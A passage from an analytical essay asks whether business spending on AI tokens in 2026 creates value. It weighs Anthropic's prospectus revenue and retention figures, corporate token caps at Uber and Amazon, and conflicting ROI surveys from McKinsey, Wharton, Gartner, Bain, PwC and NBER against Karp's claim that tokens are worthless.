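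Higgins reported no direct reply from OpenAI or Anthropic, but noted that both have policies against training their models on business customers' data. Those policies are relevant to Karp's accusation that the labs take their customers' know-how, but not to whether the tokens are worth the price.

One unnamed lab insider did answer Higgins, dismissing "Karpian theatrics" and saying that Karp "does well talking his own book". In finance, talking your own book means publicly recommending investments you already own. The description is fair, but the insider also had an interest, and the remark didn't show that customers were satisfied.

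## What does business spending on AI show?

Business spending on tokens is easier to check than what Karp's customers tell him, at least for Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. It filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 and revised it several times, including in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 17 November. Its shares began trading two days later, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Investors can sue over false figures in a prospectus, so those figures deserve more trust than claims in a television interview or a sales presentation.

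### What Anthropic's customers pay

The table draws on two sources. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives quarterly results from the filing, and *Anthropic*, the research firm Sacra's profile of the company, gives fuller figures. The growth and operating loss for January to March are calculated from Sacra's totals for longer periods.

| 2026 | Revenue | Increase on previous quarter | Growth | Operating result |
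|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | $2.7 billion | 132% | −$1.7 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

Over the nine months, customers paid Anthropic $33.2 billion, thirteen times as much as in the same months of 2025. Metered use, the kind of purchase Karp was complaining about, brought in $26.3 billion of that, or 79 per cent, and subscriptions the rest.

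More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September. Together they supplied 74 per cent of its revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay $1 million or more a year and 250 pay at least $10 million. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay $100,000 or more.

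Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means that a group of existing customers was paying about nine times as much as the same group had paid a year earlier. In June, before the filing came out, PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, had used a figure of 140 per cent and counted that as a strength.

A lab can report retention of 900 per cent even if most of its customers have cut their spending. Suppose it had 100 customers a year ago, each paying $100,000. If 95 of them now pay half as much and the other five pay $17 million each, the total rises from $10 million to almost $90 million, which is retention of about 900 per cent.

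Anthropic's revenue is concentrated, but a handful of very large customers did not produce its growth. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion. Everyone else paid about $24.9 billion, nearly ten times what all customers together had paid in the same months of 2025. That total includes new customers, so it can't replace the retention figure. Anthropic also depends less on its largest customers than it did. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12 per cent of revenue in 2025 (McEachran, 2026, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*), but no customer exceeded 10 per cent in the first nine months of 2026.

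Programming probably accounts for most of the business spending. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Enterprise plan users who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. If an office worker's time costs $50 an hour, Claude pays for itself by saving that person an hour and a half a month. That should be easy to achieve, but employers may also overlook a bill that small. Engineers who run coding agents can cost twenty times as much or more, and most complaints about runaway bills concern them.

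A lab can also increase sales by selling below cost, and heavy use would then show only that customers want tokens at that price. Anthropic's accounts don't fit that explanation well. Sacra calculates that Anthropic took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter, and $1.72 in the third. The third-quarter operating loss included about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, and Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity it had to rent at short notice and at high prices. Some customers may have paid less than their tokens cost to provide, but business customers as a group paid roughly the full cost.

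Anthropic's growth could still overstate the growth of the market, because Anthropic took some of that business from OpenAI. In April it overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data that Axios cited from Ramp, a corporate card provider that can see what its clients buy. Axios added that OpenAI was reportedly missing its revenue targets. A company that switches from OpenAI to Anthropic adds to Anthropic's revenue without increasing total business spending on tokens.

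Switching is unlikely to explain most of a thirteenfold increase, though, and use was also growing elsewhere. In May Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, said its monthly use was 3.2 quadrillion tokens, seven times as many as a year earlier. Consumers use some of those tokens, so the figure only roughly indicates business demand.

### Overspending and rationing

In early 2026 many large employers wanted their staff to use as much AI as possible. Kahn (2026) describes in *Tokenmaxxing is over* how engineers at Meta, Amazon and OpenAI competed on leaderboards, some of them informal, to use the most tokens. The Star's *Companies push employees to use AI* (2026) reports that Accenture and Coinbase told staff that their careers, or even their jobs, could suffer if they didn't adopt AI. Starbucks tied a quarter of its tech employees' bonuses to departmental goals that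 include AI adoption.

Kahn invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Managers at Amazon had begun to judge people by their token use, and some employees had agents do pointless tasks to keep their numbers up, as the Financial Times first reported. This is the clearest known case of tokens that created no value in Karp's literal sense. Amazon closed its leaderboard, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had told his staff much the same thing in April.

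Uber is the best-documented case of a company spending its whole AI budget early. The American Bazaar reports that Uber had encouraged employees to use AI "as much as possible" and ranked them by how much they used. In April its technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said Uber had spent the year's AI budget in about four months. A spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) that Uber now limits each employee to $1,500 a month on each agentic coding tool, such as Claude Code or Cursor. Employees can exceed the limit with permission.

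A company that spends a year's budget in four months, three times the planned rate, has forecast badly, but the work may still have been worth the money. Uber's managers didn't know whether it was. Andrew Macdonald, the chief operating officer, said on a podcast that the spending was harder to justify if he couldn't connect it directly to useful features, and that "that link is not there yet," according to *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (Tan, 2026).

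The software developer Simon Willison (2026) saw the cap as a hint that Uber gets something for its money. He calculated that an engineer with two coding tools could spend up to $36,000 a year, about 11 per cent of the $330,000 that the median Uber engineer in the United States earns. Most engineers may spend far less, but managers who thought the tools did nothing would be unlikely to set the cap so high.

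At the end of May, Bradley Olson of the Wall Street Journal described other businesses that had used up an annual budget in three months or seen their bills double or triple (reposted in JL 2026, *Companies Begin To Ration AI For Employees As Token Costs Skyrocket*). An executive at a large financial institution had complained to Matan Grinberg, who runs the coding company Factory, that staff were spending hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. Some of them were asking the most expensive models the simplest questions or just making small talk.

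The closest thing to a measurement of waste, also reported in the Journal, comes from EntelligenceAI, a startup that pooled data from more than 2,000 companies using advanced coding tools. It found that only 18 per cent of their token spending went into code that reached users. If that is right, then to cover the total spending, the shipped code has to be worth at least five and a half times the tokens that went directly into it. That may be achievable, because an agent's run costs so little compared with an hour of a programmer's time. The other 82 per cent was not necessarily wasted, because programmers also discard many drafts and experiments when they write code by hand.

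Some cutbacks have more than one explanation. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) cites a report in The Verge that Microsoft cancelled most of its Claude Code licences, partly because of the cost. A Microsoft spokesman told the Journal that cost was not the reason and that the company wanted its staff to use the same tools. Microsoft has its own coding assistant, so it had a motive to drop a rival's product even if that product was paying for itself. Meta, too, told its engineers in June to use an in-house assistant where they could.

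AI rationing had spread well beyond a few well-known companies. Walmart capped the use of an in-house agent. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* draws on leaked chats, emails and dashboards from half a dozen companies, including Amazon, Adobe, Atlassian and Citi. Managers there were pleading with staff to choose less powerful models. By contrast, The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’* puts spending at the most AI-obsessed firms at $7,500 per employee per month, five times what Uber allows for one tool.

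That spring, an AI consultant told Axios that a client had spent $500 million in one month after failing to set limits on its employees' Claude licences. Other outlets repeated the figure, but it is the least certain of the spring's stories because its only source is an unnamed consultant describing an unnamed company. To spend that much under Uber's limit of $1,500, a company would need about 333,000 employees to reach the limit in the same month. The sum would have been about 13 per cent of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter. The story could still be true, since the client supposedly had no limits, but it needs better evidence.

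### Moves to cheaper models

Karp said in July that his customers were giving up tokenmaxxing for open-weight models that did similar work at a fraction of the cost, according to the Star-Telegram. Cursor, which makes one of the two coding tools that Uber named, did build its Composer 2.5 model on the open-weight Kimi K2.5. But the Journal's reporting suggests that many companies hesitate to use open-weight models because several of the cheapest come from China.

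A company doesn't need open weights to save money, since the labs sell cheaper models alongside their best ones. Andy Markus, AT&T's chief AI officer, told Tan that a less advanced model can cut costs by as much as 90 per cent and that most jobs don't need the newest one. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, expected to pay Anthropic about $300 million in 2026. Kahn reports that Benioff wished for a "smart router" that would send each query to the cheapest model able to handle it.

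None of these buyers was giving up on tokens. If AT&T can do a job for a tenth of the price, it was overpaying before and could fairly complain about the old bill, but it still wants the job done. Some switching has nothing to do with price. Sacra mentions Spellbook, a legal software company that moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product. Spellbook's move illustrates the fear of losing business to a lab rather than disappointment with what tokens can do.

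### Spending after July

Anthropic's customers spent $5.4 billion more in the third quarter, which began the day Karp spoke, than in the second. If most business customers had shared his customers' anger and acted on it, Anthropic's revenue should have fallen, or at least stopped growing. Contracted revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned also rose, from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. The Star-Telegram had raised the possibility that the frustrated companies were still signing large contracts with the labs in private. Some customers were signing such contracts, though these figures don't show whether the frustrated companies were among them.

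Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, and the increase was also smaller in dollars. Price cuts and discounts were one cause. Anthropic estimated that they reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back would raise third-quarter growth only to about 52 per cent, so the cuts and discounts directly explain little of the slowdown. Their net effect may be even smaller, because some customers presumably used more after prices fell.

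The caps and the pleas to use cheaper models may explain more of the slowdown, since companies introduced many of them shortly before the quarter began. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it largely to the quality of Anthropic's models, several of which users disliked while OpenAI's were improving. He also mentions claims that business use dips every third quarter, and he expected growth to pick up in the fourth. If he is right about the models, much of the growth Anthropic lost went to a competitor, where customers kept buying tokens.

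Sacra's estimates cover a slightly later period than the accounts. It estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue, the current pace of sales scaled up to a full year, rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. That 23 per cent growth in about three months was a further slowdown from the third quarter. The October figure is still about 70 per cent above the pace of April to June, when companies were discovering that their budgets had run out. On these figures, the backlash slowed the growth in spending but did not reverse it.

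Even a fall in revenue wouldn't have proved Karp right, because customers' bills can also shrink when tokens become better value. Rijo quotes Anthropic's statement in the filing that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. A company that switched to the newer model and gave it the same work would spend about 40 per cent less. It would have to give the model about two-thirds more work for Anthropic to earn as much as before.

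### From spending to value

Companies are buying nine times as many tokens, but this is only limited evidence against Karp's claim. Economists call the reasoning behind it revealed preference: people's purchases are better evidence of what they value than their complaints are. This reasoning works well when buyers can easily stop, spend their own money and know what they are getting, but businesses that buy tokens reliably meet only one of these conditions.

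Customers can easily stop paying for AI. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitment, as Fried notes. Its $13.8 billion in contracted revenue would cover less than eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace, which is very little for a company with customers this large. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, had named customer retention and contract length as the figures to look for in the filing. Together, these figures count against Karp, because customers stayed and spent more with little contractual obligation to do so. According to Sacra, companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out, so a customer dissatisfied with one can switch without learning a new kind of tool.

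However, the people who use the tokens are mostly not spending their own money. An engineer chasing a bonus or a place on a leaderboard benefits from using tokens whether or not the employer does. This must have inflated spending early in the year, but it can't be the main reason for the growth. By June, Amazon and Meta had taken down their leaderboards and Uber had its caps in place, yet Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half in the following quarter. Less visible pressure to use AI probably outlasted the leaderboards, since a company can stop ranking people by tokens and still ask about AI in their performance reviews.

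Olson writes that executives spent freely partly to show Wall Street that they wouldn't be left behind. In a survey that Boston Consulting Group published in January, 94 per cent of senior executives planned to keep investing in AI even if it didn't pay off in 2026. The firm advises companies on adopting AI, so it may have surveyed an enthusiastic group. But if the figure is even roughly right, continued buying in 2026 is poor evidence of a payoff that year, because nearly all of these executives planned to buy either way.

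Most of these businesses could also afford to spend money on AI that creates no value. The Fortune 500 companies that pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year spent less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. For a company with expenses of $20 billion a year, that is less than $20 million a year. That sum matters to the department that overspends, but the company as a whole could pay it for years without finding out whether it got anything back.

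Many buyers are still finding out what the tools are good for. Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president at Amazon, called the cost shock a normal phase in adopting a new technology, according to Fortune (2026). Claude Code was released in February 2025, and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, in January 2026. Companies that expanded from a small trial to the whole engineering department would produce a very high retention figure whether or not anyone had measured the results. The retention figures for 2027 and 2028 will be more informative, because by then finance directors will have seen at least one full year of large bills and will have a basis for comparison.

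Some of the money comes from buyers who resell the tokens. A software company that builds Claude into its own product gains from every token its customers pay for, even if those customers get nothing out of it. Its purchases are evidence that it can sell the product, but they don't show whether its customers get value from it. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but these are mainly a sales channel, and the companies that buy there may well use the tokens themselves.

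A smaller group of buyers isn't using the models for ordinary business. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its nine-month revenue, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers breaking its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, which means querying a model on a huge scale to train another model on its answers. Those customers plainly think the tokens are worth buying, but their reasons have little to do with whether Claude helps an insurer or a carmaker.

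Even after these deductions, the spending is hard to reconcile with the claim that no tokens create value. Thousands of large customers would all have to be making the same mistake, on a larger scale each quarter, even though they are free to leave. Spending is much weaker evidence about whether the average company comes out ahead, because trials, fashion and pressure from above could keep companies buying at a loss for a year or two. It also can't show how large any gain is, because the price doesn't depend on results.

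The caps are more informative than the totals. Tokens are usually free to employees, so it makes sense for them to keep using tokens that help at all, even when a dollar of the employer's money saves only ten cents' worth of time. Without a limit, companies should expect to pay for a good deal of work that isn't worth its cost, along with work that is. A cap is a crude remedy. If Uber's managers had believed that coding agents were useless, they could have cancelled them and saved the whole amount. Instead they let each engineer spend up to $1,500 a month per tool and ask for more, which makes people decide which tasks are worth the money.

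Other companies did the same. Tan reports that Meta still expected to spend billions on AI in 2026 but was looking for savings that would leave its results as good as before or better. AT&T kept the most powerful models for the tasks that needed them. These buyers think some of their tokens are worth the price and others aren't, which is close to Karp's complaint in June.

Caps don't prove that the last tokens were wasted, though. Uber imposed its limit after going over budget, and a company that is over budget may have to cut even spending that pays for itself. Matt Kropp, the technology chief of Boston Consulting Group's BCG X division, said there was "definitely waste happening" but warned that holding employees back just as they were learning to use the tools could be counterproductive.

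## What returns do companies report?

Spending figures don't show whether companies gain more from AI than they spend on it, so consultancies, universities and economists have asked them. The best-known results from 2026 range from 80 per cent of business leaders seeing a positive return to 3 per cent of organisations getting the savings they wanted. Karp could cite the low end of that range, and the labs could cite the high end. The surveys contradict each other less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different people different questions.

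### Personal gains and operating profit

The consultancy McKinsey runs one of the broadest surveys. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June, when many companies were discovering that their AI budgets had run out.

Eighty per cent of the respondents who use AI at work said it had made them more productive. Only 37 per cent said it had added anything to their company's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes), a measure of operating profit. That share barely changed from the 39 per cent in McKinsey's previous survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), while the proportion of companies scaling AI across the whole business rose from 38 to 44 per cent over the year. McKinsey classed about 6 per cent of respondents as high performers, meaning that they credited AI with at least 5 per cent of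 EBIT and described its effect as significant.

Of the roughly 1,490 people who answered the question behind the 80 per cent figure, 72 per cent were top executives or senior managers, and only 195 were individual contributors, who manage nobody. Answers varied little by rank, so the high share of senior staff probably didn't distort the result much. But people can feel more productive without producing more, and experiments can test whether output actually rises.

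The 37 per cent figure doesn't show that the other 63 per cent of companies get nothing for their money, mainly because AI bills are small compared with a large company's profits. A company with annual expenses of $9 billion and EBIT of $1 billion might spend 0.1 per cent of its expenses, or $9 million, on tokens. That is a larger share than Anthropic's big Fortune 500 customers as a group spend with Anthropic. If the tokens save the company $18 million, its ROI is 100 per cent, but its EBIT rises by only 0.9 per cent, which an executive could easily miss or attribute to something else. To become a high performer on that token budget, the company would need a net gain of about $50 million, an ROI of more than 550 per cent.

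Tinkoff and colleagues found direct evidence of such hidden gains. Even respondents who reported no effect on EBIT said AI had brought financial benefits in particular parts of the business. Among all respondents whose companies use AI in supply chain management, 41 per cent said it had cut costs there in the past year. The figure for software engineering, where the largest token bills arise, was 33 per cent. Nearly a third of respondents also said their company had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents, a saving that would not appear under "AI" in the accounts.

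The 37 per cent figure reflects respondents' opinions. Profits also rise and fall with prices, wages and demand, and few respondents can have worked out what their company would have earned without AI. Some may have been wrong to credit AI, and others may have missed an effect it had. Still, the flat result counts against the claim that AI is already transforming corporate profits. If large gains were common, more companies should have noticed them as they used AI more widely.

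About 20 per cent of respondents said that operating costs, including tokens, had limited their company's use of AI. The figure was 25 per cent in technology companies, about twice as high as in consumer goods and retail. High performers reported cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as other respondents. The sample included only 92 high performers, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the direction of the difference fits poorly with Karp's claim. If companies limited their use because tokens were worthless, the limits should be most common among those that gained least.

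### What managers mean by a positive return

The 80 per cent figure for positive returns comes from *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (October 2026), by the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school and the market research firm GBK Collective. They surveyed 1,416 leaders and employees at large American companies. Eighty per cent of the leaders reported a positive ROI from AI, but only 28 per cent called it strongly positive. In 2025, Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective put the share with positive returns at three in four.

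"Leaders" here means managers and everyone above them, many of whom will have chosen the tools or asked for the budget. They were also more positive than their staff on other questions. For example, 78 per cent of leaders thought employees received adequate AI training, but only 56 per cent of entry- and mid-level employees agreed. Leaders may still be right about returns, but this gap is a reason not to accept their answers without other evidence.

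Many managers who report a positive ROI probably haven't calculated one. In the 2025 survey, 72 per cent of leaders said they tracked ROI metrics, but the examples included productivity and throughput, the amount of work that gets done. A team can produce twice as many reports without earning or saving its employer any money. *Enterprises report AI maturity but struggle to show ROI* (Sugue, 2026) describes a survey of 500 technical decision-makers by Komprise, a data-management company. On average, only 28 per cent had quantified their ROI from AI. The share was highest in customer service, at 38 per cent, and lowest for operational savings, at 21 per cent. Komprise and Wharton surveyed different people, and Komprise profits when companies believe they need to tidy up their data. But if its figure is roughly right, far more managers report a positive ROI than have calculated one.

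A smaller survey shows that executives use the term "ROI" loosely. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026) covers 60 senior technology executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Between 90 and 100 per cent, depending on the industry, rated their ROI over the past twelve months as positive, but only 5 to 10 per cent said they were getting a full return. At least half in every industry expected full payback to take five to six years.

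Under the usual formula, an investment has a negative ROI until it pays for itself. A company that spends $10 million on an AI system and gains $2 million a year from it needs five years to recover its money. After the first year its ROI is minus 80 per cent, even if the system works as planned and an executive might fairly call the results positive. The survey shows that "positive" can mean "heading in the right direction", but its percentages are very rough because it had just 60 respondents across three groups of industries (if the groups were equal in size, 5 per cent would be a single company).

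The Wharton survey also found that 35 per cent of departments that judge AI by growth reported strong returns, compared with 13 per cent of those that judge it only by efficiency. AI may do more good when companies use it to grow, or growth may just be easier to claim, because sales rise for many reasons and a department can credit AI with customers who would have come anyway. The survey can't separate these explanations, so the headline advice to measure growth might improve the reported ROI without improving the business.

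In November, Deloitte, another firm that advises companies on AI, found that some companies were finally seeing a return but still lacked insight into what worked, according to *The progress is real* (Hale, 2026). A company without that insight is very unlikely to have added up its return project by project. Deloitte also tends to ask people close to the work. Its earlier survey, *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), covered more than 3,200 business and IT leaders directly involved in their companies' AI initiatives, and people rarely say that their own projects wasted money.

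### Missed targets

The 3 per cent figure comes from Gartner, a research and advisory firm, which presented it at a conference for human resources executives in late October. Gibson (2026) reports in *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI* that Gartner claimed 97 per cent of organisations cannot achieve "desired cost savings through productivity alone".

Under that wording, the 97 per cent includes any company that fell short of the savings it desired or didn't get them from productivity alone. A company that wanted to cut costs by 20 per cent and managed 12 per cent is included. A company that reached its target partly by replacing an outside contractor apparently is too. Neither company would have reason to say that its tokens created no value.

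Some coverage soon dropped Gartner's conditions. TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) left out the word "desired", which made it seem that 97 per cent of organisations could save nothing through productivity. Kelly's *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point* (2026) went further in its headline, which reported that just 3 per cent of companies recorded cost savings from AI, although the article's summary kept Gartner's qualification. A reader who saw only that headline would think that Gartner had largely confirmed Karp's claim. Moore's *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (2026) stayed closer to Gartner's finding by referring to productivity and savings goals.

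The figure is also hard to assess because Gartner's announcement, as Gibson reports it, gives no sample for it, though it does for two other surveys, one of 297 human resources chiefs and one of 1,865 employees. Gartner's analyst CV Viverito nevertheless concluded that organisations "will not generate cost savings from AI at this point". He added that 38 per cent of companies were over budget on AI and 85 per cent planned to spend more next year.

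The returns Gartner reports depend heavily on the question it asks. Gartner (2025) reported that one in five AI initiatives achieved a measurable ROI. In another Gartner survey, 45 per cent of managers thought AI had met their expectations for improving their teams' work. Gartner then surveyed 1,303 people between January and April 2026, at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million, IT-Online reports. In that survey, according to Clover Infotech, companies that constantly tracked their returns and reviewed weak projects reported positive returns on 81 per cent of their AI initiatives.

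Even the 81 per cent is less impressive than it looks because, as TechInformed points out, Gartner's public release doesn't define how large a return must be to count as positive. High performers also drop projects that do badly, which raises their success rate if they leave those projects out of the count. Low performers didn't know the return on 29 per cent of their initiatives. Gartner also found that about 11 per cent of organisations didn't know what their function had spent on AI in 2025, so they couldn't calculate an ROI.

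The consultancy Bain & Company, whose survey Axios cited as evidence of the corporate backlash, also compared companies' savings with their targets. Bain's *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why* covers 951 companies worldwide. The most common target, set by 37 per cent, was to cut costs by 11 to 20 per cent. Among the companies that measured the outcome, nearly 40 per cent had savings below that range.

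The rest of the results are more encouraging. The Decoder's *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets* also reports that 43 per cent of companies saved more than 10 per cent, and 14 per cent saved more than 21 per cent. More companies therefore saved over 10 per cent than under it, and some of those that saved less may have set a low target and met it. Bain asked about automation in general, including older rule-based software that uses no tokens, so its results are weak evidence of what a dollar of tokens brings in.

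Bain's stronger point is that many companies approve new AI spending based on savings they expect from the last round. Bain called this "a circular bet with a structural leak" (*AI savings misses should make executives uncomfortable*, The Star, 2026). If those savings are smaller than expected, the company faces a budget shortfall even when the AI pays for itself.

Executives do seem to expect too much too soon. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents thought AI would shrink their company's workforce within a year. When Tinkoff and colleagues asked a year later, only 14 per cent said it had. Many companies whose AI was worth the money would miss targets based on forecasts like these.

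### Companies that see no gain

Surveys in which companies report no benefit of any kind come closest to Karp's claim. In January 2026 the accounting and consulting firm PwC published a survey of 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries. TechSpot reports that 56 per cent of them had seen neither lower costs nor higher revenue from AI.

Fifty-six per cent is "many" by any reasonable standard. Some of these chief executives may never have checked for gains, but even if four in ten of them hadn't, the rest would still be about a third of everyone PwC asked. The survey is good support for the claim that many buyers gained nothing they could see, at least up to the end of 2025.

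BCG's *How Leaders Build an AI-First Cost Advantage* gives a similar figure, with 60 per cent of companies reporting "minimal or no value" from AI. That category is less useful because it combines companies that gained a little with those that gained nothing, and a small gain can still exceed a small bill. Nearly two-thirds of companies also told BCG that the expense of scaling AI was uncontrollable, which supports the complaints about bills better than the complaint about value.

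The most careful survey of this kind appears in *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper that the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published in February 2026. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They chose companies to represent each economy instead of relying on those that volunteered to answer questions about AI. About 70 per cent of the companies used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported that it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

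This result mostly concerns companies that had barely started using AI. The three years it covers began in early 2023, before AI agents were sold to businesses. The executives who responded used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and a quarter didn't use it at all. A company that pays for a few chatbot subscriptions can't gain or lose much from them, and it isn't the kind of customer that would be livid about its token bill.

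All of these surveys count companies, while Karp was talking about tokens, and a small group of companies buys most of the tokens. Anthropic earns about three-quarters of its revenue from fewer than 12,000 customers. If most of the companies that see no gain are light users, they could account for a small fraction of all tokens. Or a few very heavy users could be wasting enormous sums while most companies do well. Researchers would have to add up the gains and costs in dollars to find out whether buyers as a group gain more than they spend, and none of these surveys did that.

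Stoller (2026), in *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix*, reports that the AI-Driven Enterprise Institute examined nearly 17,000 AI projects at the large American companies in the S&P 500. Only 3 per cent had a reported financial result, such as cost savings or new revenue. The match with Gartner's 3 per cent is a coincidence, because Gartner counted organisations that met their targets. Among the 479 projects in which Anthropic or Claude was named, the figure was about 2.5 per cent, or roughly twelve projects.

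These percentages measure how often companies disclose a result, and a company may have good reasons to keep one private, such as preventing competitors from copying it. But companies also have an incentive to publicise successes, so the low rate suggests that most projects produced no impressive numbers. The institute's chief executive, Paul Cheek, thinks most companies "have yet to realize a real financial benefit from much of anything".

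One of the exceptions directly contradicts the literal version of Karp's claim. Domino's used to pay an outside consulting team thousands of dollars a month to track competitors' prices and promotions. It now spends $20 to $30 a week, or at most about $130 a month, on agents that run on Claude. Even if the consultants cost only $2,000 a month, the agents cost about a fifteenth as much. The figures come from Brainbase Labs, which runs the agents and has an interest in promoting them, and they don't show whether the agents' work is as good. But the reported saving is so large that Domino's would still be spending less even if the figures were far off.

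### How 80, 37 and 3 per cent can all be true

The company with $1 billion in EBIT could appear on either side of these statistics. It spent $9 million on tokens and saved $18 million, but its board might have approved the spending because a manager forecast savings of $30 million.

If Wharton asks the manager about ROI, the manager will correctly answer "positive", because the tokens earned twice what they cost. If McKinsey asks an executive whether AI has contributed to EBIT, the executive may well honestly answer "no", because a change of 0.9 per cent is hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else on that year's profits. If Gartner asks whether the company has achieved the savings it wanted, the answer is also "no", because it fell $12 million short.

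| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wharton and GBK Collective, October 2026 | Leaders among 1,416 people at US enterprises | Any positive ROI, in the leader's view | 80% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues (McKinsey), May–June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Any contribution to EBIT | 37% |
| Gibson on Gartner, October 2026 | No sample given | Desired savings through productivity alone | 3% |
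| Bain & Company, 2026 | Those of 951 companies that measured savings | Size of cost savings from automation | Nearly 40% saved 0–10% |
| TechSpot on PwC, January 2026 | 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries | Lower costs or higher revenue | 56% saw neither |
| Yotzov and colleagues (NBER), February 2026 | Almost 6,000 executives in four countries | Effect on jobs or productivity over three years | More than 80% saw none |

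The example shows only that the answers are compatible, not that most companies outside the 37 per cent are doubling their money. A company that spent $9 million and saved $4 million would also report no effect on EBIT and a missed target, and its manager might still describe the ROI as positive because the tool saves time. This company could therefore give the same survey answers as the one in the example, although it lost $5 million and the other gained $9 million.

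The 80 and 37 per cent figures also come from different groups of people. Wharton surveyed American managers at large companies, while McKinsey surveyed people worldwide, nearly two-thirds of whom worked for organisations with revenue of $1 billion or less. Some of the gap would probably remain if the same people answered both questions, because an effect on EBIT is a stricter test than a positive impression, but it is unknown how much.

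### The 95 per cent figure

Before these surveys, people who argued that business AI doesn't pay usually cited a claim that 95 per cent of pilot projects fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Challapally, Pease, Raskar and a colleague at NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project on infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025, they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

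The report's opening states that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return. The number behind this covers only AI tools built for a specific task, and a tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Sixty per cent of organisations had looked into such tools, 20 per cent had reached a pilot, and 5 per cent had put one into successful use.

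So the 95 per cent includes the 80 per cent of organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the failure rate was 75 per cent. By contrast, 40 per cent of organisations had successfully introduced a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, although according to the report these tools mostly helped individuals and did little for profits.

Critics objected to the small sample, the vague test of success and the short time companies had to see results. They also noted that NANDA's recommended solution, agents that remember and learn, resembled the technology it was developing. These objections are fair, but the mismatch between the headline and the numbers is a more serious problem. Even so, a failure rate of 75 per cent would have been a poor result, and the critics did not show that most pilots had produced a return.

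In August 2025 Fortune reported that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, and technology shares fell the next day. Palantir's dropped by more than 9 per cent, though investors were also reacting to Sam Altman's recent remarks about an AI bubble.

*Enterprise AI Adoption Grows as Leaders Demand Measurable Returns* called Wharton and GBK's survey of more than 800 decision-makers, published that October, "a strong rebuke" to the MIT study. The survey was weak evidence against the study, because managers can feel that their AI spending pays off even when pilots have a high failure rate. A company might abandon three projects and make enough from the fourth to cover them all. The same article described the MIT finding as 95 per cent of projects having failed. In October 2026 TechSpot was still repeating the number, but as the share of AI implementations that don't increase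 profits.

The figure was also out of date by then. NANDA finished its research when Claude Code was about four months old and before companies had the agents that produce today's large bills. Even an accurate failure rate from early 2025 would be poor evidence about the tokens Karp's customers were buying in July 2026.

### Who conducts the surveys

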